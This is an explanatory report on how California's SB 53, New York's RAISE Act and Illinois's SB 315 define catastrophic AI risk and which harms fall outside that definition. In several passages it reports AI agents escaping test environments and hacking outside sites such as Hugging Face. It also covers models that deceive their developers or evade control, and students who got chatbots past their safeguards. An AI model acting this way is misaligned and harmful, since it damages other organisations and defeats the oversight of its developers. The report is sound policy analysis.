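# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic harm, and what the definition leaves out

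## The state laws on frontier AI and the kinds of harm at issue

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require the largest developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess "catastrophic risk" from those models, publish how they do so, and report serious incidents to the state. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both, a risk is catastrophic only if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Many harms that people associate with AI, such as biased hiring software, emotional dependence on a chatbot, mass persuasion and job loss, do not fit this definition because they build up across many people and separate events. Neither law requires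 developers to look for them.

The models in question are called frontier models. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado describes "frontier" as a label for a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could pose unusually serious risks. A general-purpose model learns from very broad data and can do many tasks, such as writing, programming or answering medical questions. Maldonado notes that defining the category in law is harder than describing it, because a definition that is too broad burdens relatively benign models.

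### How the laws came about

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cites that inaction as a reason for California's own measures. The state's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

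That same year Newsom convened a group of AI researchers and other experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener then reworked SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to carry them out. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

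The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 reflects an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because developers hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it. Public bodies can then check their claims.

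California's legislators also gave a more practical reason in the findings that open the act, archived online by AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The dangers they listed were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings do not mention discrimination or the other slow-building harms.

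New York amended its law into one nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced most of the original. The law firm Cooley compares the two versions in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The December text barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and required an annual independent audit. The March amendment removed both rules and copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its disclosure duties.

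Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an act with California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, plus an annual outside audit from 2028. For New York, the paper gives a threshold of 100 people for catastrophic risk and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs for a frontier model. Both figures come from the December text, and the March amendment had already removed them.

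California may soon go further. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up stronger measures, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). According to Moses, the agencies' brief covered mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. All four would tighten the checks on developers, but none by itself adds a new kind of harm that developers must assess. In early December Newsom was planning another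 order to prepare agencies for new safety bills before the legislature passes them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### What the laws require, and of whom

A company's obligations depend on how much computing it uses to train a model and on its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must meet considerably more requirements.

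The central duty of a large frontier developer is to write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework, although the law sets almost no standard for what the company must commit to in it.

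A frontier developer must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may put all of this in its system card, the longer document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish at release. Because companies also run powerful models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of that internal use, normally every three months.

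Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents. The term covers four things:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that ends in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

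If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Deadlines for other incidents are longer and differ by state.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
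| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

These penalties are small for companies with revenues above half a billion dollars, and in California and New York they apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no matching fine. The state can punish a missing document, a false statement about risk, an unreported incident or a broken promise, but neither law lets it block a release because a model looks dangerous. The immediate effect of widening the definition of harm would therefore be more assessment and disclosure, without a ban on anything.

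### The compute threshold and Anthropic's disclosure

The number of computing operations used to train a model is a proxy for how dangerous it is, and models do not become hazardous at exactly 10^26. The measure is useful because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it after further training.

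In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave reason to doubt how well the 10^26 threshold tracks the frontier. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from social media that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the statutes also count.

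Read literally, this means that most of the year's Claude models may not be frontier models in the legal sense. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would owe no transparency report under the wording of both acts, even if the model outperformed everything else on the market. It would also owe no incident report if the model went wrong. California encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

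Anthropic may still be covered by the laws. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the compute threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. If even one did, Anthropic still needs a framework, though it has to apply only to the models above the threshold. It is also unclear which operations count. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the definitions do not settle whether the larger model's operations count towards the smaller one's total. New York's original text expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the March amendment dropped that provision. A developer may also go on publishing system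 cards for every model it releases, whatever its size, but it is uncertain what a state could compel if the developer stopped.

California's legislators expected the law's threshold to become outdated. They found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They also instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". One criterion is whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under the law. The present definition does badly on this criterion if Kaplan is right about the public estimates. In AGORA's copy of the act, the list of definitions for review does not include "catastrophic risk", so the state has no routine for reconsidering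 which harms the law covers.

### Three levels of harm

A common way to sort those harms comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023), by a team led from Google DeepMind. The team proposed examining an AI system at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how its widespread use affects society. They argued that testing the model alone is necessary but cannot establish that a system is safe, because whether an output causes harm depends on who receives it and in what setting.

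At the level of capability, a tester can ask the model questions and mark the answers, for example to check whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a common painkiller for a small child. The tester needs no patient and can repeat the question a thousand times before release. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a computer network are also at this level, although they take far more expertise to run.

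Interaction harm arises between a system and the people who use it, and includes manipulation and bad advice that a person acts on. It can also develop gradually, as when a teenager confides in a chatbot every night and slowly stops seeing friends. Each reply may be kind and accurate, so a tester who marked them one by one might find nothing wrong. The harm lies in the pattern of use, which can only be seen by studying the user over weeks or months.

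Societal harm appears across a population or an institution. If several hundred employers in a region sort job applications with the same model, and the model slightly underrates applicants from one ethnic group, people in that group will get fewer interviews everywhere they apply. Each employer may have too few applicants to notice the pattern. Job losses and distorted public debate are also societal harms, and it can be hard to tell how much of either AI caused, let alone one company's model.

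SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus mainly on what a model can do. In its framework, a developer must set out how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the assessments it summarises at release follow from that. The laws also require incident reports, which California's legislators wrote help to monitor the effects of AI once it is in use. But an incident counts only if it is one of the four kinds above, which include neither the teenager's isolation nor the missing interviews.

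Some people who want to keep the laws as they are consider these harms serious, but think that other statutes address them better or that nobody can measure them before release. Those who want to widen the laws reply that the companies best placed to study the harms have little reason to do so unless a statute requires it. The two sides disagree about whether a law that requires developers to assess what their models can do should also require them to assess how those models affect users and the society around them.

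## What counts as a catastrophic risk under the statutes

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. California's definition is in section 22757.11(c) of its Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. New York's is in section 1420(3) of its General Business Law, and its wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026. Under both, a risk is catastrophic only if all of the following are true:

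- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people would be killed or seriously injured, or the damage to property would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- The incident would involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.
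- None of the exclusions applies.

A risk must meet every part of the definition, and only two parts can be met in more than one way. The harm can be either casualties or property damage, and any one of the three listed kinds of conduct is enough. A disaster that killed thousands of people would fall outside the definition if the model had done none of the three.

Reaching a casualty or damage threshold is not enough to make a risk catastrophic, though short summaries can give that impression. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a brief guide to the California bill, describes a catastrophic risk as a model's ability to kill or injure 50 or more people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the single-incident test and the listed conduct, and it misstates the casualty threshold, which is more than 50 people.

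The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, applies the single-incident requirement to both deaths and property damage. It lists both thresholds and then states that such harm "must arise from a single incident" in which the model does one of the listed things. The statutory sentence is easy to misread because the words about a single incident come directly after the words about property damage. A reader could apply them to property damage alone and conclude that any 51 deaths would count, even across separate incidents.

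### Risk, contribution and the two thresholds

The definition concerns risks, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. But neither act gives a probability at which a risk becomes "material". If a developer believes its model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a thousand people, the statutes don't settle whether that risk is material. The developer decides this itself when it sets the thresholds in its frontier AI framework.

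The model's contribution to the harm must also be "material", but the model need not be the only cause or even the main one. If a terrorist kills people with a weapon that a model helped to design, the model may have contributed materially even though the terrorist is plainly responsible. Because the definition covers storage and use as well as deployment, it includes harm from a model that someone steals from the developer's servers or that the developer runs only internally.

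On the most natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries count as 51 people. Casualties and monetary damage are counted separately, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would fall below both thresholds. Neither act defines "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a severe psychiatric illness would qualify. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data might count, as a destroyed building would.

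### What makes an incident single

Neither act defines the general term "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the two states' rules with the European Union's and finds no definition there either. Incidents are easy to count when a bomb goes off, but much harder to count when one piece of software does the same thing to thousands of people. The paper lists several unsolved questions, including when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is a new incident or part of the old one, and how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people or separate deployments.

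### The three kinds of conduct

A weapons risk counts if the model provides expert-level help, even if a person does all the physical work. A cyberattack or crime counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The statutes list four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense, which covers many kinds of fraud.

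A model cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, so the definition depends on whether the same conduct by a human would be one. Murder and theft depend partly on what the offender intended or knew, and neither act explains how to judge that for a model. The definition probably also leaves out some accidents. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) running the controls of a chemical plant might misread a sensor and cause an explosion that kills 60 people. The risk of such an explosion would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because nobody attacked a computer, a human who made the same honest mistake would not be a murderer, and the agent was doing the job its user gave it.

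Evading control is the broadest of the three because it doesn't require a weapon or a crime. The acts don't define it, but it would presumably include a model that copies itself to an outside server, or an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. Evasion counts only if the incident could pass the casualty or property threshold.

### The exclusions

A developer can disregard the risk from information that its model gives out if people can already get that information in a substantially similar form elsewhere. The other source cannot be a foundation model, the statutes' term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't disregard the risk from its chatbot's answer just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't cover the risk from actions a model takes as an agent.

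How much the exclusion for public information covers depends on what counts as a "substantially similar" form. The facts needed to make a pathogen might all be public but scattered across forty papers that only a specialist could piece together. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the user through making one. By that reasoning, a working set of instructions is not substantially similar to the papers it came from.

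The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, such as a military operation that uses a model. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

The last exclusion, in a separate section of each act, is that a fall in the value of equity (shares and other ownership stakes) does not count as damage to property. Suppose an unsupervised agent destroys $400 million of equipment at a listed company, and the company's shares then lose $2 billion in value. Only the $400 million counts, so the incident falls below the threshold.

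### How the wording changed

The definition developed from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, used the term "hazardous capability" and covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used "critical harm" instead. It referred to "mass casualties" without specifying a number of deaths, and set a financial threshold of $500 million. It also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, a catch-all that the later laws lack.

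New York's bill had thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion when it was introduced in March 2025, according to the text printed by the New York State Senate. The Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows that both figures remained when the legislature passed the bill. California arrived at similar numbers that summer. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version with a threshold of more than 100 people. By September, California had lowered the threshold to more than 50 people, and New York copied that figure in its March 2026 amendment.

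| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial harm | Single incident required? | Cyberattack directed by a human covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | No | Yes, if the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more people | At least $1 billion | No | No |
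| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, final texts | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Yes | No |

Many pages about New York's law still give the old figure, especially those lawyers and journalists wrote when Hochul signed the first text in December 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, for example, gives the figure as 100 or more people and uses the term "critical harm". Both come from the first text, which will never take effect.

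Halving the casualty threshold widened California's definition, but other changes that summer narrowed it. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the September text kept only "single incident". It no longer covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack, only an attack without meaningful human oversight. It also replaced a reference to serious or violent felonies with a shorter list of murder and assault, and added exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost equity value.

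The committee's September analysis lists other changes to the bill and attributes them to an effort to meet opponents' concerns. Amendments removed the independent audits that the committee had added in July, which would have started in 2030. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models used internally, and would send confidential summaries to the state instead. A new defence protected false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

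The amendments also cut back incident reporting. The July version of the bill required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and any loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to rights in money or property. By September, the bill required them to report either kind of incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. The July version also required developers to report any model that deceived them to get around its controls, but the final act requires this only if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

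### Six invented cases

Someone with little training uses a frontier model to make a virus and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. Legislators had this kind of event in mind. If the model gave expert-level help beyond what was available elsewhere, the risk passes every test. The deaths all come from one release, even if the victims fall ill weeks apart and in different cities. It would be less certain that the deaths could be counted together if the attacker released the virus in three cities in three different months, killing 20 people each time.

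Suppose that over two years, 60 people who had talked to the same chatbot about suicide kill themselves. The number of deaths is high enough, but they are 60 separate events. Even if a court treated them as one incident, the case would not qualify, because the chatbot did none of the things on the statutes' list. It gave no help with a weapon of mass destruction, and it did not escape anyone's control, at least if it was talking to users as it was trained to. Criminal law generally treats encouraging a suicide as a separate offence from murder, and that offence is not on the list.

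Suppose employers use software built on a frontier model to sort job applications, and it wrongly rejects a million people. Nobody dies, but the applicants lose wages that could easily add up to more than $1 billion. It's hard to describe pay from a job someone never had as their property. The losses also come from a million separate decisions rather than a single incident, and rejecting an applicant is not on the statutes' list of conduct, even when the reason is unlawful discrimination.

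These two cases suggest that the list of conduct excludes more than the single-incident test, which critics of the definition often focus on. If the legislatures deleted only the word "single," the definition would still not cover the suicides or the rejected applicants.

If an unsupervised agent stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. Theft without human oversight is also among the conduct the statutes list. But the thefts would meet the definition only if they counted as a single incident.

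A state could argue that 100,000 thefts by one agent count as a single incident, since the agent used one method in one continuous operation. California's act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer could answer that there were 100,000 victims and 100,000 transfers, and that legislators deleted the words that would have covered them, "scheme, or course of conduct". The outcome would depend largely on how the agent carried out the thefts. Breaking into one bank and emptying 100,000 accounts overnight looks like a single incident, much more so than spending eight months telephoning people separately with a different story for each.

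Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write malicious software, chooses the targets, approves each step and does $3 billion of damage to a power grid. The risk of such an attack does not count as catastrophic, because a human oversaw it. It would have counted under SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53. The boundary is unclear, and AI agents are making it more so. If the criminal types one instruction and an agent carries out the attack overnight, it's doubtful that the human oversight was "meaningful".

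If a model invents a story about a bank's finances and the bank's shares lose $5 billion in value in an afternoon as the story spreads, the loss doesn't meet the threshold, because lost equity value doesn't count as damage to property. The conduct probably wouldn't qualify either. Spreading a false story is not on the list unless it amounts to theft or extortion, for example because the model's purpose was to cheat particular investors out of their money.

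### The 2026 test incidents

Several real events in 2026 came closer to the definition than most of these cases. One was the July hack of Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Mission Local reported on further incidents, made public later, in which systems from Anthropic and Meta entered other organizations' live computer systems without permission. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

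The conduct in such cases broadly resembles what the statutes describe. A model that breaks into another company's systems without supervision may be carrying out a cyberattack, and one that leaves its test environment may be evading its developer's control. But nothing in these accounts suggests more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so no catastrophic risk had materialized. Loss of control of a model, or access to its weights, is reportable on its own only if someone dies or is injured.

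The remaining category is a model's deception of its developer, which a company must report even if nobody is harmed. The exception for tests might not protect the company here, because it covers only tests designed to bring out this deception, not tests of hacking skill. But a model can leave its test environment through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. To be reportable, the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The text is therefore consistent with the state's conclusion that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported.

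The breach might have qualified under earlier wording. If it cost Hugging Face money, it could have counted under the July 2025 wording as a loss of control that damaged rights in money or property. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both covered a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Pho reported that Wiener thinks California should have kept the original bill. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

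OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues expected such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

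An event that a company doesn't have to report can still affect which risks it has to assess in its framework, because a risk is easier to foresee once something like it has happened. After the summer of 2026, a large frontier developer would find it hard to argue that an unsupervised attack by its own models on an outside company was unforeseeable. It would still have to judge whether such an attack could plausibly do $1 billion in damage.

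### What depends on the definition

Nearly every substantial duty in the two acts refers to catastrophic risk, including those covering the framework, the risk assessments in a transparency report and the summaries of internal use. Only the basic facts in a transparency report, such as the release date and intended uses, don't depend on the definition. A company could therefore study how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers, find something alarming and leave it out of all these documents without breaking either law.

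The ban on false statements has the same limit. A developer must not materially mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A company that falsely claimed its model showed no racial bias would not violate these provisions. This is less clear if the company had voluntarily included a promise about bias in its framework, because the acts define a framework as a document about catastrophic risk.

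California's Labor Code protects employees who disclose a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The code repeats the act's definition of catastrophic risk but refers to foundation models, so it also covers models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. Only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents qualify, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An employee who discovered that a model was encouraging self-harm would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

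Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to California's and New York's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also adds a yearly independent audit of whether a company complies with the act, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. An auditor could catch a company that skipped its promised tests for biological weapons, but couldn't fault it for never testing for discrimination, because the act doesn't require such a test.

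The laws go further than the definition mainly in incident reporting. A developer must report a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury, and the injury need not be serious. Members of the public can also submit reports, although the state may choose not to review them. For damage to property alone, however, the full threshold applies. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described above. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations can require a provider to report a serious incident.

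### Who can change the definition

SB 53 has a procedure for updates, as Newsom's spokesperson said, but it does not extend to the kinds of harm. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern which models and companies the act covers. The July 2025 version included a stronger power, which would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but it did not extend to the kinds of harm either.

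New York's law allows broader recommendations. From 2028, its new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends to the act and any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The recommendations aren't limited to particular definitions, so the office could, for instance, study the effects of chatbots on their users and advise the legislature to add them to the act.

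The office can also make rules to implement the act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Only the legislature can change the definition. It is less certain whether the office could require developers to publish what they know about other harms. New requirements must be consistent with the act's underlying purpose, and the examples in the text are follow-up information about critical safety incidents, plans for sharing information, and copies of frameworks. A developer that objected to a rule on emotional dependence, for example, could reasonably argue that the act's purpose is to deal with catastrophes.

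## The case for limiting the laws to catastrophes

SB 53's supporters had different interests. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), also lists labour unions, child-safety groups and Anthropic as supporters. Senator Scott Wiener wanted to support AI's benefits while "guarding against material risks". Anthropic told the committee that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

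These are reasons to make developers assess catastrophic risks, but not to leave other harms out of the laws. A defender of the narrow definition has to show that catastrophes differ in a relevant way from harms like discrimination or emotional dependence. The four main arguments are that frontier models add more to the danger of catastrophe than to other dangers, that society can't recover from a catastrophe as it can from other harms, that the danger begins with the developer, and that a short list of harms produces better reports.

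### What frontier models add to existing dangers

The experts Newsom convened after his 2024 veto advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of earlier tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives search engines as an example of such a tool. A chatbot that tells someone what they could have found in a minute of searching adds almost no risk, even if the subject is dangerous.

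As a case for the narrow definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. A law on frontier models should cover the dangers that those models add to.
2. Frontier models add to the dangers of weapons, unsupervised attacks and loss of control, because earlier tools could not do these things for people who lacked expertise.
3. Discrimination, propaganda and unhealthy attachments existed long before frontier models.
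4. The law should therefore cover the listed conduct and leave the other harms out.

The committee's staff supplied the claim about expertise. They wrote that before frontier models, each item on the list "would have required expert-level knowledge".

That fits weapons best. The staff describe a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students asked chatbots for help creating a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the safeguards and had a list of four candidate pathogens with detailed instructions. The staff mention no comparison group that had only a search engine, so it's hard to tell how much the chatbots added. More recently, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

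The claim fits unsupervised attacks and crimes less well. A large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, as the staff point out, but stealing a wallet or assaulting a stranger never required expert knowledge. The new risk is that software might commit such crimes with no person directing it. The staff also write that frontier models can operate with little or no human prompting, but that point concerns autonomy rather than expertise.

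Expertise is even less relevant to the risk that a model evades control. Even an expert could not have made a search engine evade the control of the company that ran it. This danger is new, so it meets the working group's test, but not for the reason the committee gave.

If novelty is enough, mass persuasion seems to qualify too. The same staff analysis cites studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, particularly when they had personal information about the person they were talking to. It also describes a secret experiment on Reddit in which bots posed as real people and tried to change users' minds. One claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. The staff warned that such methods could undermine democratic institutions if used at scale. A campaign that wanted a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters would once have had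 to hire thousands of skilled canvassers, and a search engine could not have replaced them. Persuasion therefore belongs on the list at least as much as theft does, but the staff don't mention it where they justify the list.

A defender could reply that a danger must be severe as well as new for the law to cover it. Persuasion kills nobody directly, and it works through the choices of people, who can hear other views and change their minds again. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that marginal risk alone explains what the law covers.

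Marginal risk better explains why the law leaves out discrimination. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a May hearing, describes automated decision systems as relatively simple software that uses historical data to make predictions for one narrow purpose. An employer can rank applicants unfairly without a frontier model, so a duty on frontier developers would address only part of the problem. This argument gets weaker the more employers use general-purpose models to rank applicants.

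### Acting on incomplete evidence

The working group's summary of the evidence seems at first to count against the narrow definition. Bommasani and colleagues followed an international report by 96 experts, which sorted AI risks by the strength of the evidence for them. The evidence of harm was clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It was unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale effects on the labour market. California's law therefore covers harms with weaker evidence than several it leaves out.

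The argument for limiting the laws to catastrophes rests on the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers must choose between acting too early and acting too late. A disclosure law helps most where evidence is scarce and waiting is dangerous. Researchers can often find out whether hiring software discriminates by studying the decisions it has already made, but they can't study how well an unreleased model helps with pathogens unless its developer lets them. On this view, the established harms need remedies more than they need another disclosure law.

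Events have since strengthened the evidence on hacking and control. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become documented concerns. A press release from the Governor of California that month, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

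But the evidence dilemma doesn't explain why the law leaves out job losses. The working group put large-scale effects on the labour market in the same category as biological attacks, and a developer may know a lot about which jobs its customers are automating. Bommasani and colleagues left labour and the environment out of their study because they understood Newsom to have asked about frontier models, and they described both as subjects for further work. They did not argue that these harms matter less, and it would be a mistake to cite them as having considered the harms and decided against covering them.

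### Harms that society cannot undo

People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes with it. A product injures some of its users, they complain or sue, the company changes the product or the legislature changes the law, and later users are safer. This works only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from. If someone released an engineered virus that spread around the world, or a model copied itself beyond anyone's reach, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. A state can therefore respond to ordinary harms after they appear, but it has to make developers look for catastrophes in advance.

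Newsom accepted the core of this argument even when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, reproduced in the committee's analysis, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Bommasani and colleagues added that good evidence need not come from harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode.

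The statutory thresholds are much lower than this argument suggests. If an AI agent steals $1.1 billion from a bank, the bank may recover the money or an insurer may pay. Plane crashes often kill more than 50 people, and investigators have made flying safer by studying them. A defender of the limit can answer that the thresholds only mark where a developer must start looking for risks. A model that could help someone kill 60 people with a virus might also help kill 60,000, and nobody could choose in advance which would happen. This answer is convincing for biological weapons but much less so for theft.

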